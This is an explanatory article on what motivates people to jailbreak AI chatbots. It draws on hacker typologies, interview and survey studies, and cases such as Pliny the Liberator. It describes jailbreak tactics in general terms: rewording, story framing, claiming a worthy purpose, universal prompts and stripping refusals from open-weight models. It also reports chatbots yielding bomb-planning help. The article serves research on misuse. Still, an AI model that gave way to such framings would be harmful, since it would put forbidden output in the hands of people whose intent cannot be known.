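# Motives of people who try to break AI safeguards, from curiosity to crime

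## What counts as breaking a safeguard, and how motives can be known

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer questions, write prose and code, and hold a conversation. The company that runs the model and offers it to users, called the provider, forbids some of what the model could produce, including working malware, help with weapons, sexual images of real people, and many less serious things. Many users try to get forbidden output anyway. Some do it for amusement, a few to prepare a crime, and others out of annoyance, ambition, professional duty or greed. A provider can respond by fixing the weakness, loosening a rule, banning the user or calling the police, and which response makes sense depends a good deal on why the person was trying.

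### Safeguards and the ways round them

A safeguard is anything that stops a deployed model (one already open to users) from giving forbidden output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more narrowly, as a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. That definition is less suited to studying motives, because providers forbid some output whose harm is disputed, and the people who dispute it are among those who try to get that output.

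Safeguards come in layers. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests. Separate programs filter what users send and what the model returns. Access limits determine who may use the model at all, or who may use it for sensitive work. For example, Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, runs a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using them for tasks that are useful to both attackers and defenders, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

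According to an update in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) series, sophisticated attackers in tests still got past layered safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, which puts *p* at roughly 7 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failure, but the arithmetic shows why an engineer might care about motive. At that rate, a safeguard would stop about 93 percent of people who try once, but only half of those with a reason to try ten times.

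The best-known way past a safeguard runs through the conversation itself. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its provider trained it or set it up to refuse. The attacker may reword the request, wrap it in a story or claim a respectable purpose. ("Attacker" here means anyone who deliberately tries to get past a safeguard, and implies no guilt.)

Other people get around the limits on access by using a stolen account or buying resold access. Resold access is use of a model bought from someone other than its provider, often through stolen accounts or keys and with weaker safeguards. Any records the provider keeps of this use are under someone else's name.

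People who use an open-weight model don't need to deal with a provider. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone can download them. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, which can remove refusals as easily as add them. Nobody can ban a person from using their own copy, and nobody else has a log of what they asked. This makes misuse harder to prevent and trace, a point from the 2026 safety report that is highlighted in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

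### One question, four people

Suppose four people ask the same chatbot to write a message that would convince a customer it came from their bank. The chatbot refuses, and each person tries again. The first is a student who finds refusals funny and wants to see how far the chatbot can be pushed. The second works in a bank branch, needs an example to warn customers with, and is annoyed by the refusal. The third is testing the chatbot under a contract with its provider. The fourth plans to send the message to ten thousand strangers and empty their accounts.

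All four have the same goal, the text of the message. A goal is the output or result that an attempt aims at. A motive is what makes the attempt worthwhile to the person, and the four have little in common in their motives. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a goal as a future event that one can work towards and measure, and a motivation as the accumulated past experience that makes a person want it. This definition of motivation is hard to use because an outsider can seldom reconstruct that experience, but can often find some trace of what the person stood to gain.

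Intention, as distinct from motive, is what the person means to do with the output. The student will close the window, the clerk will print the message on a poster, the tester will file it and the fraudster will send it. Motive still matters, because people can intend the same act for different reasons. A fifth person, whom the bank dismissed last month, might send the same message to the same customers for the pleasure of seeing the bank in the newspapers. Both the fraudster and this ex-employee fit Bengio and colleagues' definition of malicious use, which is using something to cause harm intentionally, but only the fraudster would lose interest if the scheme paid nothing.

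Nobody can infer the harm from the motive, either. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a self-spreading program that brought down the early internet, and he did so, in a phrase that Inie and colleagues quote, "simply to see if it could be done". Guru and colleagues account for such cases when they score the risk of misuse. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, partly because an inexperienced user with no harmful intent could experiment with a coding tool and stumble into a working exploit that can spread by itself.

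Skill is what an attacker can do without help, both in getting past the safeguard and in using the output. Any of the four might be the most skilled. The student may have spent a year of evenings on the hobby, while the fraudster may know little beyond how to send bulk mail.

Permission concerns the attacker's relation to the provider, and the tester has it in writing. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that somebody can fix them. It is usually done with permission but does not require it, since a hobbyist who reports a flaw unasked does the same work for the same purpose. Inie and colleagues extend the term to such hobbyists, which seems reasonable, but they also define red teaming as non-malicious. The problem is that no study of red teamers could then find malice among them.

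### Where the reward lies

The most useful question about a motive is what reward the person is after. The reward may be the attempt itself, recognition from others, the refused answer, upholding a principle that the refusal violates, a repaired flaw, money, or damage to others. We can test whether a reward is the motive by asking if the person would still make the attempt with that reward removed and everything else unchanged.

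| Where the reward lies | What would take it away | Who would then stop |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt itself | A model that answers at once | The student |
| Others' recognition | No audience | Someone who posts each success online |
| The refused answer, or a principle | The same answer from a search engine, or a provider that drops the rule | The bank clerk |
| A repaired flaw | A provider that never repairs anything | The tester |
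| Money | Nobody who pays | The fraudster |
| Damage to others | A target out of reach | The dismissed employee |

Two of these placements need defending. The tester earns a fee but doesn't belong under money, because that fee depends on the provider hearing about the flaw, while the income of someone who sells access to a jailbroken model depends on the provider not hearing about it. A scheme that grouped them together would be useless to anyone who had to respond. The fraudster does belong under money because, although the victims' losses are real and foreseen, the fraudster would take the same sum if there were no victims. The dismissed employee, who wants to cause harm, would turn that offer down.

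Psychologists divide motives more coarsely, into intrinsic (doing something for its interest or enjoyment) and extrinsic (doing it for something further, such as pay or praise). On a strict reading, only the first row of the table is intrinsic. Inie and colleagues also count concern about the harms of AI as intrinsic, which stretches the term, because someone who breaks a model to warn the public has the further goal of being heard.

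The subtraction test can mislead when a person has two motives and either would be enough. Suppose the student enjoys both the game and the applause, and would carry on if just one of them were taken away. The test then seems to show that neither matters. To correct for this, researchers can also ask whether each reward would have been enough alone, and accept that some people will have more than one motive.

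### What the older hacker typologies offer

Researchers were sorting attackers by motive long before chatbots. In *The Development of a Meaningful Hacker Taxonomy*, Rogers (2005) proposed eight types of computer hacker, classified by both skill and motivation. Novices, who run other people's tools, want thrills and acceptance. "Cyber-punks" want media attention and sometimes money. Insiders want revenge on an employer. Petty thieves and professional criminals want money, old-guard hackers want an intellectual challenge, and "information warriors", who attack or defend the systems that commanders rely on, act from patriotism. Rogers included virus writers only as a placeholder, pending more research.

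Rogers arranged the types on a circle, or circumplex. A type's position around the circle represents its motive, so neighbouring types have similar motives, and its distance from the centre represents skill. The term appears in the title of a later article, *A Two-dimensional Circumplex Approach to the Development of a Hacker Taxonomy* (2006). More recent versions show each type as a weighted arc instead of a single point, so one type can have several motives at once.

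The eight types sort people by inconsistent criteria. "Insider" describes access, "virus writer" a product and "novice" a level of ability, while petty thieves and professional criminals share a motive but differ in competence. The evidence was also thin. Rogers complained that many earlier studies relied on the popular media, personal observation and "pseudo self-report surveys", and presented the circle as a basis for testing. A later study, *Exploiting the digital frontier*, merged Rogers's scheme with three others into five simplified types and explored which motives, such as curiosity, money and revenge, went with which kinds of computer misconduct. *Hacker mind set*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, acknowledges that "we really know very little" after almost twenty years of research.

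Lists of hackers' motives have lasted better than lists of hacker types. Chng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Hacker types, motivations and strategies*, merged eleven classifications from three decades into thirteen types and seven motives, and concluded that hackers often hold several motives at once. Savka (2025), in *Primary drivers for teenagers’ illegal hacking*, names the seven as curiosity, money, notoriety, revenge, recreation, ideology and sexual impulse. For curiosity and recreation, the reward is the attempt itself. For notoriety it is recognition, and for revenge it is damage to others. Ideology has to be split, because it can describe both a person who thinks adults should be able to read what they like and a person who wants to cripple a hospital for a cause.

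The seven include neither the wish to get a flaw repaired nor the simple wish to get an answer from a machine that has just refused to give it. None of Rogers's eight types resembles the bank clerk. The clerk is more like the early iPhone owner who, as Inie and colleagues recall, jailbroke the phone to change the background picture.

The larger change concerns skill. The older schemes could tie motives to levels of skill because hacking required it. Intellectual curiosity belonged to the old guard since hardly anyone else had the skill to act on it. Inie and colleagues argue that language models made it possible for the first time to hack computers in ordinary language, with no particular knowledge of computing, and that anyone who can read can also judge whether the attack worked. The student at the chatbot may therefore have an old-guard hacker's motive and a novice's ability. Rogers's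 circle has room for that combination, close to the centre on the old guard's side, but none of the eight types falls there. Skill may also distinguish hackers less at the outer edge of the circle, where it is highest. The news site CyberScoop concluded from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers both state-backed and criminal users, that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals.

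### What each kind of evidence can show

The request itself reveals almost nothing about motive, because people with different motives can type the same words. Some attackers also invent a worthy purpose to get past the safeguard, so the reasons people give a chatbot are among the least trustworthy. To learn their motives, researchers have to ask people directly, watch what they do before and after the attempt, or wait until someone catches them.

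Of these methods, only surveys can show what share of users try to break safeguards. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) anonymously surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in the United Kingdom. They asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task, whether the respondent had then tried to get the output anyway, and if so, why. Respondents could therefore be counted as jailbreakers without thinking of themselves that way. Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations.

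The questionnaire's weak point is its list of reasons. It offered entertainment, exploring boundaries and getting specific information, and it included exploring boundaries only because volunteers in a pre-test had suggested it. Respondents could write in another reason, and two did. A questionnaire is poor at finding motives that its writers did not think of or chose to leave out. Research on young hackers has the same problem. Of the ten studies that Savka reviewed, half relied on one set of self-reports almost twenty years old, and none included money as a motive.

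Even with a perfect list, a survey would probably miss the criminals because there are too few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one regular user in 10,000 is planning a crime. A sample of 906 would then have about a 9 percent chance of including even one such person, who would still have to admit it.

Interviews can capture reasons that shift in the telling or contradict each other, which tick-boxes cannot. They also miss criminals, but because of how participants are recruited. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in public discussion of jailbreaks, asked each of them to suggest others, and recorded the conversations on video. A fraudster is unlikely to publish working methods under a traceable name, have friends who would pass that name to a university, or agree to a recorded call, so most of the filtering happens before the interviews begin. The interviewers add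 that participants would be unlikely to disclose anything illegal. Researchers can reach offenders who have stopped, but only in small numbers. *Hacker journeys* (Machande, Joinson and Smith, 2025) draws on interviews with seven former hackers about how they got into illegal hacking and out of it. Such interviews leave out people who never stopped, and the seven were explaining their past behaviour with hindsight.

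Competition records are excellent evidence of technique and effort, because organisers can keep every attempt, including the failures that people forget or leave out of interviews. But they are nearly worthless as evidence of motive, because the organiser sets both the goal and the prize. An entrant who would have competed without a prize leaves the same record as one who came for the money. In HackAPrompt, a global contest, the task at almost every level was to make a model print one fixed phrase, and Inie and colleagues wonder whether that affected how people approached it.

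Researchers can look for evidence of criminal motives in underground markets, which now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), an announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP. A listing with a price is decent evidence that the seller wants money, but weak evidence that the product works, because it is an advertisement. It is evidence of almost nothing about the buyer, who could be a fraudster or a student looking for a chatbot that never refuses.

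Providers can observe conduct directly, sometimes over months, including what a person asked for next, what they built and whom they aimed it at. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic flags accounts using detection tools, staff, outside partners or public information. Investigators then review the activity and identify who is behind it "where the evidence allows", and the company bans the accounts involved. The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify. Harmless users drop out at every stage, which is appropriate for a process meant to stop abuse.

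Invented figures show how drastic the effect on the statistics can be. Suppose 100,000 people try to get past a refusal, and 50 of them are criminals. If the provider catches half the criminals and wrongly bans one in 10,000 of the rest, it bans 25 criminals and 10 others. Criminals then make up 71 percent of the banned accounts but only 0.05 percent of the people who tried. Anyone who mistakes the first percentage for the second will wrongly conclude that most people who attempt jailbreaks are criminals.

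Providers' reports also tend to sort cases by type of harm rather than motive, so readers have to work out motives case by case. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, has seven harm areas, including influence operations, fraud, biological misuse and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A provider also knows only about the use of its own models. It loses track of people who switch to a copy of an open-weight model, and its records show people who use resold access as someone else.

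Court files contain the most detailed evidence about individuals, because investigators can seize devices and read what a suspect wrote to friends as well as to a chatbot. But a prosecutor generally has to prove what the accused meant to do, not why, so a file may contain thorough evidence of intention but little about motive. The accused also have an interest in giving the most forgivable reason they can. Files exist only for people whom the police identified, and Rogers judged that professional criminals "tend never to be caught". Published cases are an even narrower selection, because organisations often keep quiet about attacks by their own staff. Moeckel (2020) could still derive seven profiles of attackers on digital banking from more than 300 public documents, but the profiles cover only attackers whose cases became public.

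## Curiosity and play

Some people try to get past safeguards because they enjoy the attempt. They may ask for a drug recipe or a way to raise the dead, but they have no use for the answer and hardly care whether it makes sense. This motive was easy to see in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when hobbyists widely shared screenshots of forbidden answers on social media.

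### Curiosity, play and art

Curious people want to know whether the model will do something. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed described thinking up such a question and then getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. If the model complies at once, the curious person has an answer and can move on. If it keeps refusing, they also learn something, but less certainly, because another wording might still work, which is probably why the interviewee kept trying for so long.

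People who jailbreak chatbots as a form of play need the chatbot to resist. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who saw each refusal as a puzzle and compared getting an answer to unlocking the next level of a game. A chatbot that answered everything at once would bore him, although it would satisfy someone who was only curious.

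People who break safeguards for fun often choose goals with no practical use. Interviewees in Inie and colleagues' study described games in which the aim was to make the model suggest cannibalism, give instructions for raising the dead or explain how to turn the world into paper clips. One of them set such challenges for friends and family. The list also included tax evasion and methamphetamine, which could have practical uses. Failed attempts can also be fun. One interviewee couldn't get the model to write a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Marvel's Drax, so had the pair discuss their feelings in the woods instead, and found that funnier.

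Some people who jailbreak models for fun seem to enjoy control more than the puzzle. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that jailbreaks can give people a sense of control over new technology, and placed Albert in a tradition going back to the phone hackers of the 1950s. Inie and colleagues likewise found that hobbyists often wanted the model to obey, while professional testers looked for ways it failed. One interviewee talked of subjugating the models and later asked the researchers to keep the remark anonymous.

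Giving users more freedom won't stop people who jailbreak for play, because they need something to beat. In *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, Pero quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting that there will be less need for jailbreaking as users gain more control over how the model behaves. That should hold for people who want a particular answer, but players can continue as long as one rule remains. Altman might understand the appeal, since he jailbroke an iPhone as a child and thought it "so cool".

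Artistic motives are harder to classify. Some of the interviewees explored language models as a new medium, and one with a background in improvised comedy treated the whole cycle of prompting, publishing and responding to the audience as play. *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (2026) similarly discusses jailbreaks as a creative practice of deliberate error that makes a system behave in ways its manufacturer did not intend. Artists who work this way use the malfunction itself as material, so a model with nothing to break would be no use to them. By contrast, a novelist whose chatbot won't write a gory scene wants the scene and would be glad to get it at the first request, so the novelist shares the bank clerk's motive rather than the student's.

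People usually describe more than one of these kinds of motive. The anonymous author of a widely shared jailbreak told Pero that it was entertaining to do in his downtime, "almost like a hobby". He also said that he had wanted to become one of the people who had written such prompts, and that jailbreaking was a response to needless censorship. He therefore described enjoyment, reputation and protest in the same interview, and there is no way to tell which would have been enough alone.

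### The first enthusiasts

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of the people behind the screenshots by video in December 2022 and January 2023, for nearly 27 hours in all. They invited the interviewees to share their screens and attack a model while they talked. The group ranged from senior research scientists to someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. With no hypothesis to test, the researchers built their account from the transcripts, labelling more than 2,000 passages and grouping the labels into 16 categories. One interviewee joined them for this work, which added an insider's knowledge but also let a subject of the study influence its results.

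Most of the 28 interviewees attacked models in their own time and mainly for intrinsic reasons. When the interviewers asked about purpose, one replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about the harm that might follow if nobody tested the models openly. Others had professional reasons, because they worked on a company's red team, did research in the field or hoped to get hired to attack models. Many mentioned the credit they got from others online.

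Inie and colleagues use "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13 and "some" for 4 to 6. But they write in one place that most participants tried to break safeguards simply for fun, and in another that many named curiosity or play as a major motive. It's hard to see how both can be exact. They did not intend anyone to turn their findings into percentages, and this apparent inconsistency is a good reason not to.

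Apart from the professionals, most participants spent an estimated 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. That is modest for a hobby, but an afternoon is long enough for many attempts.

Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees were men. Inie and colleagues approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. The researchers hypothesise, for others to test, that they found so few to approach because women are on average less interested in tinkering with technology. They recruited the most visible attackers, which left out criminals and harmless people who played alone and never posted a screenshot, so the sample probably leans towards those who liked having an audience.

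The timing of the interviews may matter more than any of this. They began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when almost everything about it was untested, and curiosity about what it will do should fade as people find out. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying that the study's general theory held up well between the interviews and publication. But Inie was mainly defending the catalogue of attack strategies, and people could keep using the same strategies for different reasons.

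*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with researchers who study red teaming, not with hobbyists, so it doesn't settle what motivates hobbyists. Several of the researchers came to the subject by watching users get round safeguards and share the conversations. One became interested after seeing anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike social chatbot.

### How many ordinary users try

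About eighteen months later, in June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed people with no particular connection to that scene. They screened 3,270 UK adults, who nearly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found 1,166 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 1,043 completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert excluded 137 who failed a quality check, contradicted their earlier answers or finished implausibly fast, which left 906.

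Of the 906 people, 231 said they had tried to get output that the chatbot had at first refused, 114 of them once and 117 several times. Grosse and Ebert give this share as a quarter, 27 percent and 28 percent. The quarter is 231 out of 906. The other two figures are based on the 834 people with a recorded answer to whether a chatbot had ever refused them. That share is 27.7 percent, which rounds to 28. Dropping the decimal gives 27, and Grosse and Ebert seem to have done this with other figures in the same table.

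Neither base is ideal for studying motives, because 483 of the 834 had never been refused and so had nothing to get around. The last row below uses the published counts to correct for this.

| Base | People | Share who tried to get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All regular users analysed | 906 | 25.5% |
| Those with a recorded answer about refusals | 834 | 27.7% |
| Those who remembered a refusal | 351 | 65.8% |

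About two in three of the people who remembered a refusal had tried to get around one. The true share may be lower, since people are more likely to remember a refusal they argued with. The survey's definition also includes people who only reworded a question. Still, trying again seems to be the usual response to a refusal.

Respondents gave three reasons almost equally often: exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries (129 mentions), entertainment (121) and getting the desired information (120). They could choose more than one, but the published counts of how many did so contain a mistake. Grosse and Ebert report 191 people with one motive, 65 with two and 38 with all three, which adds up to 294, more than the 231 who tried at all.

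The correct figure follows from the other totals. The three reasons drew 370 mentions. The 65 people with two motives account for 130 of these, and the 38 with three account for 114. That leaves 126 mentions, one for each person with a single motive. Adding the 65, the 38 and the two respondents who wrote in some other reason gives exactly 231. The published 191 equals 126 plus 65, so it appears to count everyone who named one or two reasons.

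By this calculation, 103 of the 231, or 45 percent, had more than one motive. Of the 120 who wanted information, 38 ticked everything, so at most 82 wanted only information. At least 147, or 64 percent of those who tried, must therefore have named entertainment or exploration among their reasons.

Some of the 147 people who ticked "fun or entertainment" may have enjoyed the challenge of getting past the safeguards. Others may have wanted only the result, such as an obscene limerick, and would have preferred a chatbot that wrote it straight away. Both motives fell under the same answer in the questionnaire.

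Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried: 168 of 520 men (32 percent), against 60 of 380 women (16 percent). The shortage of women in the earlier interviews was therefore probably not due only to who agreed to talk. Women named entertainment least often (21 of the 60) and men named information least often (85 of the 168), but Grosse and Ebert could not rule out that this difference in motives was due to chance. They also found more attempts among people who rated themselves as good with chatbots, and among the newest and the longest-standing users. But none of the traits they tested predicted who would try when they used a regression (a statistical model that weighs several factors at once).

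Newer surveys cover the use of chatbots for fun but not refusals. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 25 percent of US adults use chatbots for fun or entertainment, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 47 percent of US teenagers had done so. Most of this use presumably involves no jailbreaking. Still, the teenage figure suggests that the UK survey may have missed something among teenagers, since it included nobody under 18.

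### Asking for bomb instructions just to see

Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old in India, was one of the hobbyists in Pero's article. He wrote his own jailbreaks and called it "just fun". Pero asked whether it bothered him that he could talk ChatGPT into explaining how to build a bomb. Pandey replied that asking out of curiosity was all right, but that if someone was actually going to make the bomb and use it, "then yeah…", and trailed off.

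Pandey based the distinction on intention, which is right if the aim is to judge the person. When someone asks for bomb instructions only to see whether the model will give them, the instructions are the goal and curiosity is the motive. The motive shows in the person's indifference to whether the instructions are correct, since any reply would satisfy their curiosity. Pero describes a jailbroken ChatGPT producing nonsense that looked like malware, a result that a hobbyist could enjoy even though it would be useless to a criminal.

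Someone who breaks a safeguard only out of curiosity has no reason to check that the instructions they get are accurate, ask where to buy the materials or come back the next day with a practical problem. Someone who does these things has developed another motive or had one from the start. But a provider may never see the difference, because a person who plans to use the instructions can also copy the first answer and leave.

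One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees thought private attacks mattered little, saying that if you get a chatbot to write something rude and only you see it, "who cares, right?" This is persuasive for insults, which have to reach somebody before they can hurt, but much less so for instructions, which do harm when somebody follows them. The curious person won't follow them, but anyone who later finds them in a screenshot or a shared account could.

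Most of these answers probably lead to no harm. If the provider could be sure that a person was only curious, answering would carry little risk, except that the text might reach someone else. But it can't be sure, and any method that works for Pandey will also work for someone who intends to build the bomb.

### Whether "jailbreaking" is the wrong word

Grosse and Ebert doubt that people like their respondents should count as jailbreakers. Many of the respondents wanted to amuse themselves, learn the chatbot's limits or get a piece of information, so Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may better describe at least the majority of cases. That description also seems to fit Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who told Metz about using a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of the American college basketball tournament. It wrongly picked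 Gonzaga.

"Exploring" is also an imperfect word, because about half of the people who tried to get past a refusal wanted information that the chatbot had withheld, and many of them may have had no interest in the technology. A better argument against the word "jailbreaking" is that Grosse and Ebert asked people whether they had tried, not whether they had succeeded. One respondent also explained that the chatbot had misinterpreted a proper request, and clearing up a misunderstanding is hardly jailbreaking.

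The more serious reply is that harmless intent does not make a jailbreak's output harmless. The word "jailbreak" describes an input's effect on a safeguard, which is the same whoever types it. In May 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to learn how well their safeguards worked. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the investigators needed less than half a day to get detailed plans for deadly bombings and attacks on the power grid. The chatbots refused at first, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). This does not prove that the plans would have worked, but the investigators' good intentions are no reason to think they would have failed.

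Grosse and Ebert concede much of this. They point out that exploration can create a threat, for instance when an employee experiments with a company chatbot that has access to customer or payroll data. They want strong safeguards in such settings but suggest that looser ones might be enough elsewhere, perhaps in a clearly labeled experimental mode. That seems a sensible way to deal with curiosity, since curious users could find out what the model does without tricking it. It would work less well for players, who would presumably try to get whatever the experimental mode still refused.

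In 2023, OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, a spokesperson told Metz. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called "democratized red teaming" one reason for releasing the models. But OpenAI also warned or suspended users who continually sent prompts that broke its rules, and could ban them. Someone who spent an afternoon trying to make ChatGPT recommend cannibalism could therefore be banned for the kind of testing the company encouraged.

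## Reputation among other jailbreakers

Some people spend an afternoon trying to get a forbidden answer from an AI so they can post it and win admiration. The answer matters to them mainly as proof that they got it. From the outside, this looks much like play, since both produce screenshots of absurd or alarming text. But someone who was playing would carry on even if no one could ever know, while someone who wanted a reputation would find another way to get one.

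A jailbreaker can hide their legal name and still build a reputation among people who know them only by a pseudonym, so anonymity isn't evidence that they are indifferent to fame.

Needing an audience doesn't distinguish reputation-seekers from protesters, because a campaigner who wants to show the public that safeguards fail also needs one. Asking whether the person would be content to publish the jailbreak unsigned helps tell them apart. A campaigner would lose some attention, since people listen more to a known name, but a reputation-seeker would lose the whole reward. Others want a reputation only because it leads to paid work, and would take the same work without the fame.

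### What the research covers

Researchers have long counted recognition among hackers' motives. In Rogers's typology, novices want acceptance from other hackers, who can judge how hard a feat was, while cyber-punks want media attention, which comes from people who mostly can't. But hacker typologies describe people who break into computers, and the same motives may not be equally common among people who try to jailbreak chatbots.

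The more direct evidence comes from interviews in which jailbreakers told Inie and colleagues about the credit they got online. The interviewers asked explicitly about extrinsic motives, which probably drew out some answers that people would not have volunteered, though few people like to admit that they are showing off. The interviews show that recognition is a common reward, but not how many jailbreakers would have stopped without an audience.

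*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists getting blocked content, malicious intent, security research and entertainment as reasons for jailbreaking, but not recognition. Grosse and Ebert's questionnaire did not offer recognition as an answer either, so it gives no estimate of how many people jailbreak for reputation. The share among ordinary users is probably small, since people have to publish a jailbreak to be recognized for it.

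### What an audience rewards

The evidence on how audiences influence jailbreakers is anecdotal and limited to a few well-publicised feats and the reactions to them, but these suggest what audiences admire.

Jailbreakers earn much of their reputation by being first. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. At 2:29 p.m., a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Prompter, and also Pliny the Liberator, posted a prompt that got past its restrictions, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The general press also pays attention to speed. When a cybersecurity researcher got past the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Spanish news agency Europa Press put the time taken, less than 48 hours, in its headline, *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026).

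Only one person can be the first to jailbreak a new model, so anyone who wants that credit has to attack within hours of its launch and has much less reason to attack a month later. Fraudsters have no such deadline, because a jailbreak is as useful to them in the third month as on the first day. If this is right, reputation-seekers should make up a larger share of attackers in a model's first days than at any later time. Providers could check this against their own records, at least for people who post their results under a name they can match to an account.

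Jailbreakers also earn respect for difficult work, but mainly from peers, since most newspaper readers could not tell a new kind of attack from an old one. Jailbreakers distinguish a prompt that gets one answer from a "universal" jailbreak, which works for many kinds of request. Pliny told VentureBeat that his jailbreak of Claude Opus was a favourite partly because it was so universal, and that he loved finding new kinds of attack.

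Outsiders can judge only whether the output is startling. A screenshot of a drug recipe startles them whether or not the recipe works, so a jailbreaker who wants attention has little reason to check. The output need not be forbidden to attract attention. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues recalled a post that reached about 100,000 people, in which ChatGPT rewrote the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

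How much a jailbreak impresses an audience is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. The jailbreak that led the US government to put Claude Fable 5 under export controls in June 2026 was so simple that a jailbreaker hoping for attention might not have posted it. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, cites the security specialist Katie Moussouris as confirming that it amounted to asking the model to fix some code.

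Audiences also reward generosity. Someone who publishes a working prompt gets thanks from people who use it, but also shows the provider what to fix. A seller of jailbroken access would lose business that way, so free publication is fairly good evidence against a profit motive. The sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, though. Pliny said in 2024 that, to his knowledge, no provider had ever fully fixed one of his jailbreaks, and that one that seemed fixed would work again after a few retries or changed words.

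Repeating a familiar jailbreak earns little reputation, so someone seeking recognition will probably move on to the next model, while others keep using the old prompts. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, grouped similar prompts into families and recorded when each was in circulation. Four families lasted between 252 and 280 days in 2023. Someone who posted a variant in the eighth month may have hoped for a little credit, but could hardly have expected praise for discovering the jailbreak. Many of the people still using those prompts probably just wanted the output.

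### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny is the best-known jailbreaker and has explained himself at some length. He took his name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who died after sailing towards the erupting Vesuvius. He told VentureBeat in May 2024 that he had started about nine months earlier, with no previous jailbreaking experience. The same article dates his community on the chat platform Discord to May 2023, before he says he started, so one of the dates must be wrong.

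That community began with a handful of friends on Twitter (now X) who had noticed his early posts. They challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions from customised chatbots and made up games for one another. The people setting the puzzles were also the audience, so play and recognition would have been hard to separate.

When VentureBeat asked why he jailbreaks AI models, Pliny first said that he dislikes being told he can't do something. He also called a new jailbreak "a personal victory over the large amount of resources and researchers" on the other side. He hoped to convince people that content filters are mostly futile, to unlock useful output such as medical analysis, and to make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. In a later podcast he emphasised freedom of information and transparency, according to a summary in Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*.

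His list doesn't include fame, and some of the reasons on it don't depend on fame. A person can resent a refusal in private, or enjoy beating a large company without telling anyone. Spreading awareness takes an audience, but the audience doesn't need to know who deserves the credit.

Even so, his conduct suggests that he cares about credit. The GPT-4o prompt he published instructed the model to print a dividing line containing "Pliny", so people who copied the prompt would get his signature with their answers. The podcast's page, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, says this "Pliny divider" is so embedded in models that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. The page also credits him with predicting a type of AI-run cyberattack 11 months before Anthropic disclosed one, and says that hackers found a class of jailbreak obvious long before academics wrote about it. These claims to have been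 first are consistent with caring about standing, although the hosts may have chosen the emphasis.

His words and conduct suggest at most that he has several motives, probably including recognition. He might continue even if nobody were watching, since he described himself as "obsessively persistent" once someone tells him no.

Pliny has certainly received recognition. *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, an online profile, reports that he has more than 100,000 followers on X. It also quotes a January 2025 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, saying that no AI company on Earth could stop Pliny for 24 hours. Pliny says people at the AI companies were "quite impressed" too.

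Not all of Pliny the Liberator's peers admire his work. A cybersecurity professional on Reddit called his exploits overhyped "slop" that relied on basic, outdated techniques, according to 0dev's *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits*. The critic also argued that sensational jailbreaks frighten the public and encourage rules that hurt open-source AI. This is one person's post, and the techniques may be old because they still work. But it illustrates how a jailbreaker can impress the public while losing the respect of specialists, who value originality more than alarming results.

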